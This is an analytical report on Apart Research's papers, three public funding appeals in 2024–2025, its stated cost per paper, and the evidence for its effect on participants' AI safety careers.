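| "Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers" | EMNLP 2024 |
| "Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation" | EMNLP 2024 |
| "Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models" | NeurIPS 2024 |
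| "DarkBench" | ICLR 2025 |

By November 2025 the total had reached 22, though Apart gave no breakdown this time. For NeurIPS 2025, it listed one main-conference paper and four workshop papers from its teams, and at least two of each from alumni. The fellowship didn't produce the alumni papers, though they may reflect well on the training. By then Apart had named eight main-conference papers from its own teams.

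DarkBench stands out among them because ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, chose it for a talk, while most accepted papers there get only a poster. ICLR's listing confirms the oral presentation by Kran and colleagues, the only one at ICLR that Apart named in its November appeal. Apart wrongly described this as being in the "top 1.8% of accepted papers". According to ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025), the conference received 11,603 submissions, accepted 3,704 and selected 213 for orals, which is 1.8% of submissions but 5.8% of accepted papers. The mistake makes the selection from accepted papers sound about three times as strict as it was, though being in the top 1.8% of submissions is still impressive.

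The Studio did not contribute to any of the seven papers in the table, because it opened after even the ICLR 2025 deadline. Apart wrote in November 2025 that "many" recent Studio proposals had gone straight to publication as NeurIPS workshop papers. It listed only four workshop papers from its teams that year, and one acceptance for a hackathon follow-up that had moved on to the fellowship, so "many" can hardly mean more than five. That would still be a good result for six weeks of part-time work.

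## The appeals for funding and the case made to donors

Apart Research asked the public for money three times in about a year. In late 2024 it wanted to grow, by mid-2025 it was trying to avoid closing, and in November 2025 it asked for smaller sums to add places, events and staff.

### Late 2024: a "safe bet"

In its first appeal, Apart Research told donors that it had become "a safe bet" and sought $452,000 for the four months from December 2024 to March 2025. Staff would cost $284,000, computing and administration $83,000, and conferences and events $46,000. The other $39,000 was for unforeseen expenses. Apart had raised just over $500,000 in the previous 12 months, so it was seeking nearly three times as much per month as before.

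In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many AI safety donors read, Apart Research said the same round would pay for all of 2025 and 2026. It also listed extras that smaller donors could fund. For $20,000, a second member of each team could attend conferences. For $7,000 to $25,000, Apart would improve its website and documentation, partly to appeal to institutional funders. For $15,000 to $30,000, it could extend promising research, for example by adapting its cyberattack tests for the UK government's AI Security Institute.

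### Mid-2025: three weeks to raise a year's budget

About six months later, Apart Research warned that its funding would run out in June 2025. It asked for $954,800 to cover the next 12 months. Most of that, $691,200, would pay for the equivalent of eight full-time employees. Travel would cost $102,000, other programme expenses $54,000, and software, offices and similar overheads $60,000. The remaining $47,600 was for Ashgro, which does Apart's accounting and provides its non-profit status.

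Apart set four milestones:

| Amount raised | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | A continued presence in AI safety and some automated tools, with cuts to staff and all programmes |
| $238,700 | Research and events for three months |
| $477,400 | Research and events until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Research and events into 2026 |

This plan was already leaner than the one from late 2024, costing about $80,000 a month instead of $113,000. But donations were slow at first. An early copy of the appeal by Apart Research (2025) shows ten people offering a total of $346, in amounts from $10 to $60. Manifund would pay out nothing until the total reached $10,000.

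With 21 days to go, a former hackathon participant who had given Apart about $300 the previous December asked on the forum whether it had suddenly lost major grants or hired too fast, and why it had no cash reserve.

Kran replied that Apart had many sources of income, but money for the organisation as a whole came mostly from three funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Apart had done better than it promised with its last LTFF grant and was confident of getting another, but the LTFF turned it down. According to Kran, the person assessing the application had rated it second-highest of all those they handled, but the fund was short of money and the request was too large. Funders had also been slow to reply, which left little time for a public campaign.

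Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped. It lists two earlier grants, totalling $130,050, for four hackathons. According to Kran, it had made a few smaller grants but had not paid for Apart's growth, for reasons Kran found hard to decipher. Kran felt that its reviews had lacked depth and that Apart never got the chance to respond to its doubts. One commenter asked whether a major funder had withdrawn and scared off the others, as had supposedly happened to the Center for AI Policy, another non-profit. A second commenter disputed that account of the Center's troubles, and Kran denied that it applied to Apart: "OP has not pulled any funding." Kran's account of the funders' reasons is second-hand.

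Apart had less trouble getting restricted funding, money that may be spent only on a named project. Kran named OpenAI's non-profit, the Foresight Institute and Schmidt Sciences among the sources. A grant to study manipulative chatbots, for example, can't be used to pay someone to organise the next hackathon. This explains how Apart could win a fair number of grants and still struggle to pay its core staff.

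The funders' records include details that Kran's reply left out. Apart said it had raised about $680,000 in the 12 months before the appeal, and Apart Research's early copy of the appeal names the sources as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $294,000 for Apart's general support, which was over 40% of the total if it arrived within those 12 months. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Seldon but not Apart. The total recommended rose from $19 million to $34 million, so a shortage of money can't explain Apart's absence, though it might explain the LTFF's refusal. The 2025 list is not quite complete, however, and doesn't show who applied.

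Kran conceded several mistakes. Apart had based its growth on how its funding rose from 2022 to 2024, and had expected donors to give more as AI advanced. It had relied too much on past success with funders and paid too little attention to funders' finances. It should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered grantmakers' questions in person, and done more to publicise its work and find donors outside AI safety. Kran still thought the team had "acted as well as we could", which is hard to reconcile with those mistakes. The question about a reserve went largely unanswered. The contingency money in the late 2024 budget would have covered about ten days of planned spending.

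Kran also argued that people in AI safety take funders' rejections too seriously. Many early investors turned down Airbnb and Amazon, and Katalin Karikó, whose research later made mRNA vaccines possible, was repeatedly refused grants. But these cases are famous because they succeeded, and many rejected projects deserved to be rejected. Kran's better argument was that grantmakers were few and overworked, so an application could fail because nobody had time to ask a follow-up question. Another commenter, whose own field the big funders had yet to support, thought having to approach traditional philanthropists could benefit both sides.

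### What the campaign achieved

Apart's donation page later showed $619,921, about 65% of the goal. This passed the third milestone and would have covered nearly eight months of the planned budget. It is unclear how much came from the campaign. In the Manifund appeal, Apart had referred readers to its website for a total "including other sources", so the figure may include grants that Apart would have received anyway.

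Apart Research survived with a smaller team, reporting "approximately 4 full-time staff" in November 2025, half the number in the summer budget. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the budget counted FTE, which includes part-time work, and at least one person on the summer team was part-time. Apart did not say who had left or why.

The programmes seem to have slowed too. The November totals for fellows and papers were the same as in mid-2025, and the Studio's total had risen by only five. The fellowship may have taken on nobody new in those months, but the November appeal lists several newly accepted papers, so some of the totals were probably out of date.

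The leadership changed twice. Around the time of the campaign, Apart Research told a supporter that Kran, listed as an advisor in the appeal, was now chairman of the board and interim chief executive, with the main task of finding a replacement. Kran was also building Seldon, which Apart called a "for-profit sister organization". By November, Kran was the "previous CEO". Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua* names the successor as Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, who had been Apart's research engineer that summer.

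The third appeal, *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025), came out on 23 November 2025, during the hackathon with BlueDot Impact. It had no overall target or deadline. About $1,000 would support one person in the Studio, $5,000 one fellow, and $12,500 a hackathon for more than 300 people. Larger donors could pay for a communications specialist ($80,000), a research project manager ($90,000) or an engineer to speed up the research ($100,000). Apart presented itself as a stable organisation working at full capacity and did not mention that it had nearly run out of money five months earlier.

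### How much does a paper cost?

All three appeals included prices for what a donation would achieve. Some of the figures below come from dividing a price for several items.

| | Late 2024 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hackathon participant | from $30 | $67 | up to $42 |
| One hackathon | $2,000–$12,000 | about $16,700 | $12,500 |
| One fellow | $3,303 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| One peer-reviewed paper | $7,266 | $25,000 | not given |

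Apart Research's stated cost per paper more than tripled in about six months, to $25,000. The work itself is unlikely to have become three times as expensive, so Apart had probably begun to count more of its costs. The late 2024 figure covers "direct costs", which Apart described as including computing, conferences and staff support. It presumably leaves out most of the cost of management, fundraising and the hackathon where the team got started. Apart didn't say what the $25,000 covers.

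Even as a direct cost, $7,266 looks low. It is almost exactly 2.2 times the $3,303 given for one fellow, which suggests that Apart assumed 2.2 fellows per paper. But Apart had more than 70 fellows on 25 projects in 2024, or at least 2.8 per project. At that ratio, a paper would cost about $9,250. Apart also claimed to have allowed for the chance that a team fails to publish, which should raise the cost further. If half the teams published, each paper would cost about $18,500.

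The other extreme is to count all of Apart's spending as the cost of its papers. Apart hoped to publish 10 to 15 papers with its $954,800, or $64,000 to $95,000 each. This overstates the cost of a paper, since the same money also pays for hackathons and training. Kran wrote that most staff hours went into the fellowship and the rest of the research programme. If that means just over half of the staff budget, each paper would take roughly $23,000 to $35,000 of staff time, before any travel or computing. The $25,000 figure is therefore a fairly reasonable, if slightly optimistic, estimate of the full cost.

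Which figure a donor should use depends on the decision. Someone paying to add a team to a programme that will run anyway should look at the extra cost, which might be close to the direct cost. In mid-2025, donors were deciding whether Apart would continue to exist, so the full cost mattered. In November, Apart argued that adding people to existing cohorts would cost much less than its average prices. That is true while staff have spare time, but Apart also said in the same appeal that it was at capacity and needed another project manager to accept more people.

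### Did Apart change people's careers?

Apart counted 26 job placements in mid-2025 and 30 that November, at more than 20 organisations. If all 30 placements were of fellows, they would represent 29% of the 105 fellows, but Apart doesn't say whether they were, and some of the people placed may have attended only a hackathon. It also doesn't define a placement or say how long after the programme a job still counts. Kran's list included jobs at METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AIforAnimals, and the co-founding of a start-up. The total may be too low, because Apart had kept little data on people at its local sites and heard from organisers in Paris and elsewhere about further career changes.

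A bigger problem is that a placement doesn't show Apart's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. People who spend a weekend at an AI safety hackathon are usually interested in the subject already. Apart then picks the best of them, and picks again before the fellowship. A group chosen for talent and persistence would do well in the job market even if the training didn't help them.

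The lack of a stipend makes this worse, because people willing to do ten hours of unpaid research a week for months are probably among the most likely to find another way into the field.

An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026, including Apart's, found that none had published a comparison group or followed up with rejected applicants. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual impact relied on what participants told them.

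Apart's survey of hackathon participants has the same weakness, but its results are more modest than one might expect. Participants gave the hackathons an average score of 8.9 out of 10 and a "net promoter score" of 64 (the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics), but they rated the effect on their decision to pursue a career in AI safety at only 5.7 out of 10. That average could mean that nearly everyone felt a moderate effect, or that about half felt a strong one and the rest almost none. Participants who had already made up their minds might also give a low score to an event that helped them a lot. Apart published neither the number of responses nor the response rate.

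Apart's best evidence is that its alumni name specific causes for their career moves. According to Apart Research, Sami Jawhar joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. This is believable because METR ran the Code Red hackathon with Apart and could see the participants' work. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding the company Asymmetric Security, and traced "all of my work in AI security" to Apart. Philip Quirke had worked in IT without AI experience, and went on to write five papers and lead research at the company Martian.

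Other people credited Apart with speeding up their careers rather than completely changing their direction. Joseph Miller, who became a full-time interpretability researcher, wrote that the hackathons had "substantially accelerated / partly caused this happening". Luke Marks, later a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the fellowship was worth one and a half to two years of career progress. If Marks is right, Apart can take credit for only that much of the later career.

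Such testimonials are strong evidence that Apart affected at least some people. They can't show how common the effect was, since Apart chose which ones to publish and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. An employer that hires an Apart fellow might otherwise have found someone equally good. Jawhar's hiring adds a researcher to the field only if METR would have left the job empty or filled it with someone who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. This objection applies less to founders such as Majid, who created new jobs.

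Apart could test the Studio's effect on careers fairly cheaply. Judges score every hackathon report, so Apart could compare people who narrowly got into the Studio with people who narrowly missed out, and check a year and a half later how many in each group work in AI safety. The two groups should be similar in ability, because a small difference in scores is mostly noise. Most of the data would come from public profiles.

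The small numbers make the results hard to interpret. Suppose that 11 of 45 Studio participants ended up in the field, compared with 7 of 45 applicants who just missed out. That would be a valuable improvement, but chance alone could easily produce such a gap. The auditor therefore suggested pooling data from several programmes, which would give a clearer answer for the field but a less precise one for Apart. A comparison near the cut-off also provides little information about the strongest participants, who may account for most of a programme's value but are also the most likely to have succeeded without it.
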